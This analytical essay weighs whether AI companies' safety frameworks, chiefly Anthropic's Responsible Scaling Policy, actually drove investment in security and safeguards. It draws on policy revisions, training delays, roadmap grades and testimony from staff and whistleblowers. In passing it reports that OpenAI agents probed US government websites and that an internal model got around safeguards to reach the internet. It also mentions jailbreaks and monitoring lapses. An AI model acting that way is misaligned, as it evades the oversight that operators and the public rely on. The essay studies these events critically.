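Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect eight days before Claude Opus 4 was released. Until then, the ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. The new version also excluded any insider who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still had to guard against employees who had no such access and could not request it.

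Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to make that possible. It also argued that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model.

The favourable reading is that Anthropic corrected an unrealistic requirement before it first applied, which fits Karnofsky's recollection that staff disagreed about what the standard covered. A less favourable one is that the company lowered the requirement because it could not meet it in time. Anthropic wrote at launch that it was still improving its protections against more sophisticated insiders, but it could have met the old standard with interim measures.

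How much the change matters depends partly on how many employees can request access, a number Anthropic has not published. A criminal who takes over one of these employees' accounts gets the same access, and the standard still covered attacks by criminals.

The timing could be a coincidence. If a company releases a major model every three months and revises its policy on unrelated dates, about 9% of revisions will fall in the eight days before a release. But this revision concerned the standard that Anthropic was about to apply for the first time, which makes coincidence less likely.

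An assessor might put the chance of such a late loosening at 0.1 if the policy drove security investment and 0.25 if it did not. That would lower a starting belief of 50% to 29%. But there is a good argument for a smaller change. A company that ignored its policy would have no reason to amend a footnote, so the revision suggests that somebody at Anthropic was checking the company's security against the text. An assessor persuaded by this might raise the 0.1 to 0.2, which would lower the belief only to 44%. Neither calculation applies to the classifiers, because version 2.2 did not loosen the safeguards standard.

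Anthropic had dropped another commitment seven weeks earlier. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company promised in 2023 not to release an ASL-3 model until it had defined ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. However, the policy's changelog lists the decision not to keep a commitment to define the next level's tests under version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025.

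By the time Opus 4 launched, Anthropic had specified the capabilities that would require ASL-4 protections, but had left most details of those protections for a later update. This did not weaken Opus 4's own protections, but it left security staff without a detailed public target to work towards next. A safety policy is supposed to act as a forcing function by setting such targets well in advance.

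### Version 3.0 and the next threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite loosened a security requirement that had not yet started to apply. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required at least ASL-4 security, meant to stop theft by states, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) recommends roughly that level of security for the whole industry, but says Anthropic cannot commit to it alone. The company's own plan for such models consists of security research projects, closer monitoring of its internal work, better testing and published Risk Reports.

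Anthropic's explanation is that a developer that pauses alone lets less careful rivals set the pace. It wrote that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. The new policy still commits it to delay development in some circumstances, chiefly when it has a clear lead or when all its main competitors have strong protections.

Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a lower research threshold. Crossing it would have required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of misalignment, but not ASL-4. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway. But the company thought models might dramatically accelerate research as early as 2027, which means it gave up its firm promise of state-level security about a year before it might have had to keep it.

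This counts against the idea that a public commitment forces a company to do whatever it promised. It is compatible with the weaker claim that the policy led to investment where the target seemed achievable. ASL-3 was expensive but feasible, while Anthropic doubted that it could reach the next level alone without falling behind.

Revisions have since become more frequent. Anthropic published five versions, from 3.0 to 3.4, in 134 days. At that pace, nearly a quarter of releases would come within eight days of the latest revision by chance, so an assessor has to look at what each revision changed as well as its date.

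In version 3.4 of its policy, dated 8 July 2026, Anthropic clarified that it would not consider the automated-research threshold crossed if overall progress was constant or slowing, even if AI tools had made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. The company said the threshold was meant to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had proved difficult to define. That may well be right, but the change deserves attention because it also rules out one situation in which Anthropic might have had to declare the threshold crossed.

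### Delays at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight model in years, meaning one that anyone can download and run. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the first delay to "something unexpected and quite amazing" rather than to safety, as Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025) reports.

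In July, days before the new launch date, Altman said OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote in a post quoted by BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Aidan Clark, who led the research, called the model phenomenal but said the standard for an open release was high.

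A careful company would want extra tests before an irreversible release whether or not it had a safety framework, and neither man mentions the Preparedness Framework in his quoted remarks. There were also ordinary reasons for a delay. Continuing research had already delayed the model once. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* points out that the Chinese company Moonshot introduced a competing model, Kimi K2, in the same week. OpenAI may have wanted time to improve on Kimi K2, though nobody has shown this.

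OpenAI paused training twice in 2026, each time after an incident. The first pause came in July after the attack on Hugging Face, and the second came in September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, attributes the September delay instead to an internal model that got around safeguards to reach the internet. On either account, OpenAI was reacting to its models' behaviour, though Condon also describes pressure from lawmakers and experts to slow down.

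For OpenAI, the better evidence comes from decisions tied to a threshold, such as the restricted launch of GPT-5.3-Codex and the pause in some internal work with Astra. OpenAI based those decisions on an assessment of what the models could do, as would be expected if it were following a safety framework.

OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025, one day before it released its o3 model, closely parallels Anthropic's version 2.2. The revision allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That month the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers had for safety checks from months to days. If the report is right, the launch schedule was determining the amount of testing.

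Meta is a useful comparison because its best-known delay had no safety explanation. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, its largest Llama 4 model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Large models are often late for such reasons, so a delay alone is little evidence of a safety framework's influence.

Google DeepMind made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the model card, the document describing safety tests. The protections may still have been ready at release. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI appears to have publicly attributed a delay to its safety framework.

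### Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November until at least January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that a six-week delay is substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

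*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the security work included protecting model weights. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. A delay accompanied by staff transfers is more convincing than a delay alone, because a company that was merely late would have no reason to take people away from model building.

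It is less clear that the policy caused the delay. *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, says the *Financial Times* reported on the eve of Anthropic's stock-market debut that the company had activated part of its RSP. If that part called for stronger security or a slower pace, the policy is a plausible cause. But Nolan, Lotz and ABC News do not connect the delay to the RSP.

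The delay could have had several other causes. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of its debut, and days earlier a coalition had declared that the company was not a safe AI developer. Nolan also mentions rumours that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, but models with such abilities are much more attractive to steal.

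Anthropic's share price closed 15.9% higher that day. Many things can move a newly listed share, so the rise does not show that investors wanted a delay, but it makes it harder to treat the delay as a sacrifice.

| Delay | Stated or reported reason | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's open-weight model, June 2025 | A surprising research result | Product quality; competing models |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | More safety tests | Kimi K2's launch; staff and computing capacity needed for GPT-5 |
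| Meta's Behemoth, May 2025 | Too little improvement | Competitors' launches; computing capacity |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Additional safeguards after incidents | Political pressure; computing capacity needed for customers |
| Anthropic's training, November 2026 | Security and alignment | Public criticism; fear of theft; computing capacity not yet available; changes to the model's design |

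The last column lists unconfirmed possibilities. Computing capacity appears in most rows because outsiders can almost never rule it out. A company whose new chips arrive six weeks late can announce a six-week delay for safety without postponing its release any further, although nothing suggests that Anthropic did so.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help it improve later models. He suggested that lawmakers require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. As in version 3.0, Anthropic has promised less on its own than it recommends for everyone. Outsiders cannot check the 14-day wait unless Anthropic publishes when the model's training ended and when its use in that research began.

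### The Frontier Safety Roadmap as a record of priorities

The Roadmap gives outsiders deadlines published in advance, which they rarely get for releases. Anthropic explains changes in the Roadmap's update log, so outsiders can see which work the company put first when two projects needed the same people. Version 3.0 describes the Roadmap's contents as public goals "against which we will openly grade our progress", not as hard commitments.

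| Goal | Original target | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| Plan what extremely secure research would need | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then graded broadly achieved |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to particular weights | 30 September 2026 | Graded achieved in full |
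| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as complete on 8 July |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution, which describes how the model should act | 1 October 2026 | Retired after partial completion |

The second goal, about the mock research environment in the Security Labs advertisement, is the most revealing. In April, Anthropic planned to give the environment isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and matching physical security. The project's first phase was to list the components needed and estimate costs and timelines by 15 May.

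On 5 May, ten days before the deadline, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September. It had decided to use the staff and other resources to speed up a broader goal, "Leveling up across the board", which involves fixing many ordinary weaknesses in its systems and has a target date of July 2027. Anthropic expected that work to improve safety more, and had begun to doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

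The company moved staff off the research project when it needed them elsewhere, despite the public deadline. They went to other security work, so the change does not show that security had lost priority. The company-wide security effort that began in April probably explains the move better than the Roadmap does. The change also partly addresses Karnofsky's worry that a focus on unusual protections for weights would crowd out duller improvements, because in this case the company put the duller improvements first.

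In October, Anthropic judged that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the delayed goal. It had built a prototype environment, tested how much the restrictions slowed work, listed the controls it needed, and begun using some of them. But it had focused on other work instead of the matching physical security.

Whether Anthropic met the goal depends on which sentence of it an assessor applies. The September deadline applied to a list and a preliminary analysis, and Anthropic reported going further than that. The wider project was also meant to include physical security, which was neglected. On the same day, Anthropic added data-centre physical security to the broader goal, which has a later deadline of July 2027.

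The grade is also simpler in Anthropic's archive of previous goals, which gives the status as "Completed September 30, 2026", although the explanation below it still mentions the gap. Someone who collected only the status lines would record the deadline as fully met.

The goal on Claude's constitution ended more ambiguously. Anthropic tested its alignment arguments with deliberately misaligned models, but less thoroughly than it had planned. It also stopped routinely running a new check on training data because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Eighteen days after the target date, it retired the goal while it reconsidered which alignment goals are most effective. Dropping a redundant check is sensible, but calling the goal "retired" obscures that the testing with misaligned models fell short.

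Anthropic sets these goals, decides when it has met them and redacts the public version, so outsiders mostly have to trust its explanation of each grade. Some goals are easier to verify than others. Anthropic is due to produce a proposal on embedded outside evaluators by 15 December 2026, and anyone will be able to see whether it appears. The broader security goal requires a "strong majority" of a list of improvements to the company's systems, which outsiders cannot inspect.

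### When a missed date is more informative

A company usually meets a goal it expected to meet, so success is weak evidence that the goal changed its priorities. Anthropic had said it was "highly confident" that it could start its security research projects by April. Suppose the chance of doing so was 95% if public goals changed its priorities and 90% if they did not. Success would then raise a 50% belief that they did to only 51%. The automated jailbreak-finding goal was more informative because Anthropic had been less sure of meeting it, though success also depended on whether a research problem was solvable.

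A missed or changed date is more informative when the company reveals what it prioritized instead. Suppose Anthropic had moved its May deadline because it needed the engineers for a product launch. An assessor might give that a 5% chance if public goals strongly influenced priorities and a 30% chance if they did not, which would lower a 50% belief in strong influence to 14%. Moving the engineers to more urgent security work would be much weaker evidence. The chances might be 30% and 40%, which would lower the same 50% belief only to 43%.

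A postponed release can also support the claim that a safety policy drove investment. If a company announces a release date and then postpones it because its protections are unfinished, it has shown that the protections mattered more than the schedule. The evidence is strongest when the company names the unmet requirement, because competitors' launches and late chips are then less likely to explain the delay.

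It also matters how a developer changes a rule after missing a deadline. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. Disclosing such a small delay suggests that staff were tracking compliance closely. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed tests. The longer interval may have improved the tests, but it also doubled the time a model could improve between them.

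A deadline is the least reliable evidence when a company meets it by doing less than it first described. The date stays the same, so a timeline of dates alone won't show the change. Before recording a goal as met, an assessor should compare the goal's earliest published wording with the work the company says it finished.

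## Testimony from current and former staff

Release dates and policy revisions show the order of events, but the people in the meetings know why those events happened. They saw which requests managers turned down, which projects kept falling behind schedule, and what changed when somebody cited the policy. Their testimony is the main public evidence of what a company would have done without its safety policy.

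Staff still have to imagine what the company would have done without the policy, though some statements depend on this more than others. An engineer who remembers a manager approving a security hire only after someone cited the policy is reporting an observation, whereas a claim that the company would never have built a safeguard without the policy is a judgement about something nobody saw. Most public testimony is of the second kind.

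### Weighing a witness

A witness's job and dates of employment matter more than seniority. A researcher who trained models may know how easy it was to copy the weights but never have seen the security budget, and someone who left in April has no direct knowledge of a decision made in July.

Specific details make testimony more credible because other people can check them, which makes them risky to invent. Statements against interest, which would harm the speaker if believed, also deserve extra weight. But some admissions only seem to be against interest. For example, someone proposing a new system benefits from admitting that the old one failed.

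It also matters when the witness spoke, because hindsight is less likely to have shaped early statements, such as the credit Sharma and colleagues gave the RSP in their classifier paper. Agreement between witnesses is valuable only if they are independent, so three people from one team who have discussed their complaints with each other add little more than one witness would.

### What Karnofsky saw

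Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is the fullest inside account of what a safety policy changed. He began advising Anthropic on its RSP about a year after the company adopted it, and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job. He reported to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of implementing it. He was therefore well placed to see the final months of preparation for ASL-3.

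But some of what Karnofsky describes began before he arrived. Anthropic reported its surge of security work in May 2024 and expanded its jailbreak bounty that August. He writes that researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the RSP created pressure to resist jailbreaks, but that choice was at least partly made before his time, and he may have learned about it from colleagues. He has better knowledge of the next stage, when many departments had to get the classifiers working in Anthropic's products.

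That stage is the basis for much of his claim that the RSP made Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak. He acknowledges that companies often complete projects involving many departments, but he argues that this goal was an odd one for a business. His strong impression is that the RSP explains the priority the goal received.

A smaller detail in Karnofsky's account is better evidence than that general impression. He helped write the report Anthropic published to explain why its safeguards met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, when colleagues have considered exempting a customer from the classifiers or changing how the classifiers work, he has repeatedly seen people object that the company would have to explain the change in the report's next update. This shows that the policy helped keep a safeguard in place, but not that Anthropic would have failed to build it without the policy.

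He is less specific about security, where he thinks the policy had mixed effects. He says the policy made capacity grow faster, but gives no staff numbers, budgets or examples of requests that managers first refused.

The policy could have worked as he describes only if everyone knew the goal, and staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. They apparently agreed on the goal for jailbreaks. On security, a team that failed to meet the harder goal of stopping sophisticated insiders could say it had been aiming for the easier one. By his reasoning, the policy should have affected safeguards more than security.

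His description of ASL-4, the next level, allows a comparison within one company. He says the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. The new goals seemed "daunting and abstract", and staff could either try long shots that would probably waste resources or improve security gradually and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

The dangers of catastrophe and theft were both growing, so if concern about either had been enough to drive the earlier work, the urgency should have lasted. It faded when the target became unrealistic, which suggests that the target had mattered. But ASL-4 was also further away, and the urgency may have faded because people tend to work hardest on the nearest deadline.

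The higher levels also affected how Anthropic judged its own models. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that protections were on track, because admitting otherwise could have required the company to pause. He does not think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. This is less credible than his admission that the pressure existed, because people are poor judges of how pressure has affected them.

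### What his position does to the evidence

Karnofsky has a stake in almost all of these events. He helped devise such policies, led the work on version 3, and had been pushing for the rewrite since February 2025. He is also married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He says his views are his own and takes significant responsibility for the change.

Some of his admissions are less against his interest than they seem, because his account of the old policy's failures also supports his own replacement for it. Version 3 replaced a commitment to pause with public goals that Anthropic thinks it can reach. To justify that change, he needed to show that public goals change what a company does and that unreachable requirements do damage. The jailbreak work supports the first point, and the trouble with ASL-4 supports the second.

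Other admissions do go against his interest. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved all the effort it received, and he accepts responsibility for having overemphasised weight security in the past. He also reports that, more than nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, a large randomised trial and other work had produced no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic may therefore have spent heavily on protections that its models did not yet need.

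In the first comment under Karnofsky's post, a critic describes dealing with Anthropic over its RSP as almost uniformly terrible, but makes an exception for Karnofsky, calling his statements "clear and reasonable and consistent across time".

The same critic disputes the success story, arguing that anyone can jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours' work, which would barely delay a serious attempt to build a biological weapon. But the critic admits to having spent perhaps five hours thinking about the subject, and the four winners of Anthropic's February 2025 challenge needed 50 hours on average. Even if the critic is right, Anthropic could have made an unusual effort because of its policy and still ended up with safeguards that a determined attacker can beat.

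The critic also recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees said that the RSP bound the company. Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect itself from state-backed hackers. If many staff believed this, the threat of a pause may have motivated them more than Karnofsky thinks. But these are one person's memories of private conversations.

An assessor might estimate an 80% chance that someone in Karnofsky's position would credit the policy with the jailbreak work if the policy drove it, and a 40% chance if it did not, since he could be sincerely mistaken. His testimony would then raise a 50% starting belief that the policy drove the work to 67%. His testimony about security supports a smaller increase, because he describes the effects as mixed and gives fewer details.

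Karnofsky writes that safety policies depend for most of their impact on some people at the company taking them seriously, and that a company that adopted one only to look good would probably change little.

Anthropic plainly has staff who believe AI could be catastrophic. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a researcher who resigned in September said the people building AI believe it "could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed. People with that belief might have built the classifiers without any policy. They are also the most likely to object when a colleague neglects a safety goal the company has made public. Conviction and policy may therefore have worked together at Anthropic, which makes its experience a poor guide to what a framework does at a company where fewer staff hold that belief.

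### Three witnesses from one OpenAI team

The best-known testimony about security at OpenAI comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, William Saunders and Jan Leike. All three worked on the company's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people, and left in the first half of 2024. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, so most of what they saw happened before then.

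In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a June 2024 interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner said he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or research secrets. Colleagues and some leaders mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some board members. By his account, the board then pressed the leadership about security, the leadership was unhappy with him, and HR gave him a formal warning.

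He did not name the incident. According to a note on the transcript, an item the transcript once linked to was not the one he meant, so the incident was not necessarily the early-2023 intrusion into OpenAI's messaging system.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported at the time that the company had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a document of ideas about future safety and security measures, which he had checked for sensitive material and sent to three outside researchers for comment. He says OpenAI told him that the earlier warning over the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again.

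An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the concerns the former employee raised internally and with the board were not the reason he lost his job, NDTV reports. The two accounts don't completely contradict each other, because OpenAI could have objected to how he circulated the memo without objecting to its contents. But if he quoted the company accurately, its reply is hard to reconcile with what it told him.

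His account is detailed, and he says he turned down equity worth close to a million dollars because accepting it meant signing an agreement that would have limited his freedom to speak. He also admits he could have been more diplomatic. On the other hand, he had lost his job and was launching an investment firm that would bet on very powerful AI arriving soon, a view that also made security seem more urgent. Fortune (2025) later described how he turned his published essays into the investment case for a hedge fund.

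William Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in written testimony that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security during his three years there (Saunders, 2024). He said there were "long periods of time" when he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This is among the most alarming public statements about access to weights at a frontier developer, and it is more credible because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime.

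Saunders gave no dates, but most of what he described about GPT-4 almost certainly happened before OpenAI published its framework. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and he left eighteen months later, in February 2024, only about two months after the framework was published.

At the same hearing, he said one reason for the weak security was that OpenAI was reluctant to take steps that might slow researchers down. *Former OpenAI, Meta, Google officials urge Congress to adopt AI safety* quotes him as saying that this reluctance came from one of the company's goals, "maintaining research velocity." Aschenbrenner similarly says that leaders told him security was the top priority but did not treat it as one when basic measures required serious money or trade-offs.

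Evidence from before the framework helps test the rival explanation that fear of theft was enough to make developers protect their weights, though it cannot show whether the framework worked. If that fear were enough, OpenAI should have had good controls in 2023, when it owned perhaps the most valuable model in the world. Saunders and Aschenbrenner instead describe serious gaps in its security. Their accounts make it more plausible that something else, such as a public commitment, could have changed how much a developer invested. But OpenAI's head of security has said that the company began investing in security years before ChatGPT, and fear of theft may have grown later.

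Leike, who led the superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, is the only one of the three whose statement clearly covers the period after the framework. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on social media that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power in the previous few months, and that security, monitoring and preparedness, among other things, needed much more of the company's attention. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and the company had a lot more to do.

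That reply is a modest admission by OpenAI that its framework had not settled the matter in five months, though that is a short time to hire engineers and build controls. Leike knew first-hand how much computing power his own team had, but he had less direct knowledge of the security team's budget. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

Counting the three men as independent witnesses would overstate their evidence, because they worked on the same team. Saunders and Aschenbrenner both complained that the team did not get the resources it needed. Suppose each man was twice as likely to make his criticism if OpenAI was neglecting security as he was if it wasn't. Three independent critics would then raise a 50% belief in neglect to 89%, while three people repeating one team's view would raise it only to 67%. The right figure is probably in between, because Saunders described specific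 weaknesses and Aschenbrenner described a specific memo.

### Testimony from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant later testimony about OpenAI is third-hand. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter that twenty members of Congress sent to Altman in October 2026 about the company's recent incidents. The letter cited a *New York Times* report that two employees had warned executives, months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time.

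OpenAI's account of the incident supports part of this, since the company acknowledged that it had a monitoring system but had not applied it to those tests. Nobody has publicly confirmed the executives' reply.

If the reply is accurate, OpenAI put its release schedule ahead of a safeguard more than two years after adopting a framework. This counts against the broad idea that having a framework makes a company put safeguards first, but less against the narrower idea that companies build the safeguards their policies name. OpenAI later said its new approach to monitoring went beyond its existing framework, so the refusal may show that useful work can be turned down when no policy requires it.

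Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also produced sworn testimony. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked on safety, testified for Musk's side in May, and that she and two other witnesses suggested the company was not properly fulfilling its mission. Campbell stayed at OpenAI for almost a year after it published the framework, leaving in late 2024. *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI's "chief futurist" and others disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments.

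Unlike podcast guests, witnesses in court face cross-examination. But lawyers choose the questions, and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was about whether the company had betrayed its charitable purpose. Even Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified mainly about Altman's honesty with colleagues, judging by Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), but the verdict was not a finding about OpenAI's security.

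In October 2026, three former employees of AI developers appeared before the New York City Council. Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*, reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, testified under subpoena, while Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, appeared voluntarily.

Kokotajlo criticised OpenAI for taking days to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. He had left more than two years earlier, so on this point he was an informed outsider. Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic the month before, said AI now writes most of the code at these companies and "people do not check it that carefully anymore". Carelessly checked code is a common source of security holes, so his remark fits Karnofsky's worry about neglected routine work. However, Coxon was speaking about the industry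 and did not mention a specific lapse at Anthropic.

Turner's account is the closest available to inside testimony from Google DeepMind. He opposed a contract with the Pentagon and sent the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed wording and oversight measures. Hassabis passed the proposals to two senior policy executives, but Google signed the contract before they had finished evaluating them. Turner's account is specific, first-hand and recent, but it concerns limits on military use and provides little evidence of whether Google DeepMind's framework increased investment in security. No named insider at Meta or xAI appears to have spoken publicly about what those companies' frameworks changed.

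| Witness on OpenAI | Period described | Use for testing the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's memo | 2023 | Almost certainly too early |
| Saunders on GPT-4 | Between August 2022 and February 2024 | Mostly too early |
| Leike | The months before May 2024 | Useful, but soon after adoption |
| Campbell | Her time at OpenAI, until late 2024 | Partly useful, though not focused on security |
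| Two unnamed employees | Months before July 2026 | Most useful, but third-hand |
| Kokotajlo on Hugging Face | July 2026 | Right period, but he had already left |

These witnesses describe how good OpenAI's security was or how its leaders ranked safety against speed, but they don't say what the company would have done without its framework. A company's security can be poor and still be better than it would have been without a policy, so their criticism doesn't directly contradict claims like Karnofsky's.

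### Why some people speak and others don't

Equity gives current and former employees a reason to protect a company's reputation, and it also gave OpenAI a way to keep them quiet. In May 2024, reporters revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company soon released most former employees from the agreement.

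Criticism from former OpenAI staff became more common in the middle of 2024, when more of them also became free to criticise the company. The increase is therefore weak evidence that security was getting worse, and the scarcity of earlier criticism is weak evidence that security had been good.

Anthropic has also used non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that some severance agreements had included them and said that anyone who had signed one was free to raise safety concerns. In version 2.0 of the RSP, published that October, Anthropic promised that non-disparagement terms would not stop people from raising such concerns publicly. That commitment may have made testimony about the policy slightly easier to obtain.

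Confidentiality is harder to remove, because companies do have secrets to protect. It also covers more than an outsider might expect. Aschenbrenner says that when he asked OpenAI which part of his document was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, although the company had publicly announced a four-year plan for his team. An employee who is unsure what counts as secret will probably leave out the dates, staff numbers and budgets that an assessor needs.

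A recent dispute at OpenAI may make staff still more cautious. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed the researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang in a case involving work with an outside evaluation organisation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", while the researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety.

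The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak had been a contact for one of the groups investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Turner and Amber Scorah (2026). Balesni says the company told him it no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch, Turner and Scorah support AI whistleblowers and are not neutral.

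Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found they had used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher. Such messages leave little evidence for either side, so the public may never learn who is right. Either way, other employees now know that contact with outside evaluators can be part of the case for firing them.

Grievance has the opposite effect. People who resigned in protest or lost their jobs have the motive and the time to speak, while someone who thinks the security team is doing well has little reason to say so in public. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are unhappy with its security and 20% of them speak out. If only 0.5% of the other 950 do, the public hears from ten critics and about five supporters, even though 95% of staff are satisfied. If the threat of losing equity cuts the critics' rate to 2%, the public hears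 from one critic and about five supporters. The balance of public statements by staff is therefore weak evidence of what most of them think.

Departures are even harder to interpret than statements. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February 2026 that safety researchers had publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week. One was Mrinank Sharma, the first author of Anthropic's classifier paper, whose resignation letter described constant pressure within the company to set aside what matters most. He would be well placed to say whether the RSP led to the classifiers, but his letter did not address that question or retract the credit his earlier paper gave the policy.

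### Whistleblower protections

Ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct. In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees, including Saunders, published an open letter pointing out that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms against people who raise concerns about risks, and to create anonymous channels for raising those concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

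California has since met some of these requests. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, whether or not the conduct is illegal. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53, which can include making false statements about following its own framework. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

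The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover a product engineer who notices a weakness. It protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not interviews with journalists. In the EU, general whistleblower rules were due to cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026, and they also rely mainly on official channels.

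Whistleblower laws will probably produce more evidence about broken promises than about whether safety policies drove investment. An employee who reports that a developer never built a control its framework required may have legal protection. But saying that the developer built the control on time, and would have done so without the framework, does not report a danger or a violation. Such a statement could easily breach a confidentiality agreement, even though it is the most useful kind of testimony for judging whether the framework made a difference.

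Companies could solve much of this problem themselves. Anthropic, for example, could let a few named employees describe what they asked for in particular cases, when a manager first refused or postponed it, and whether the RSP changed the answer. If the accounts left out how the resulting controls work, they would give an attacker very little help.
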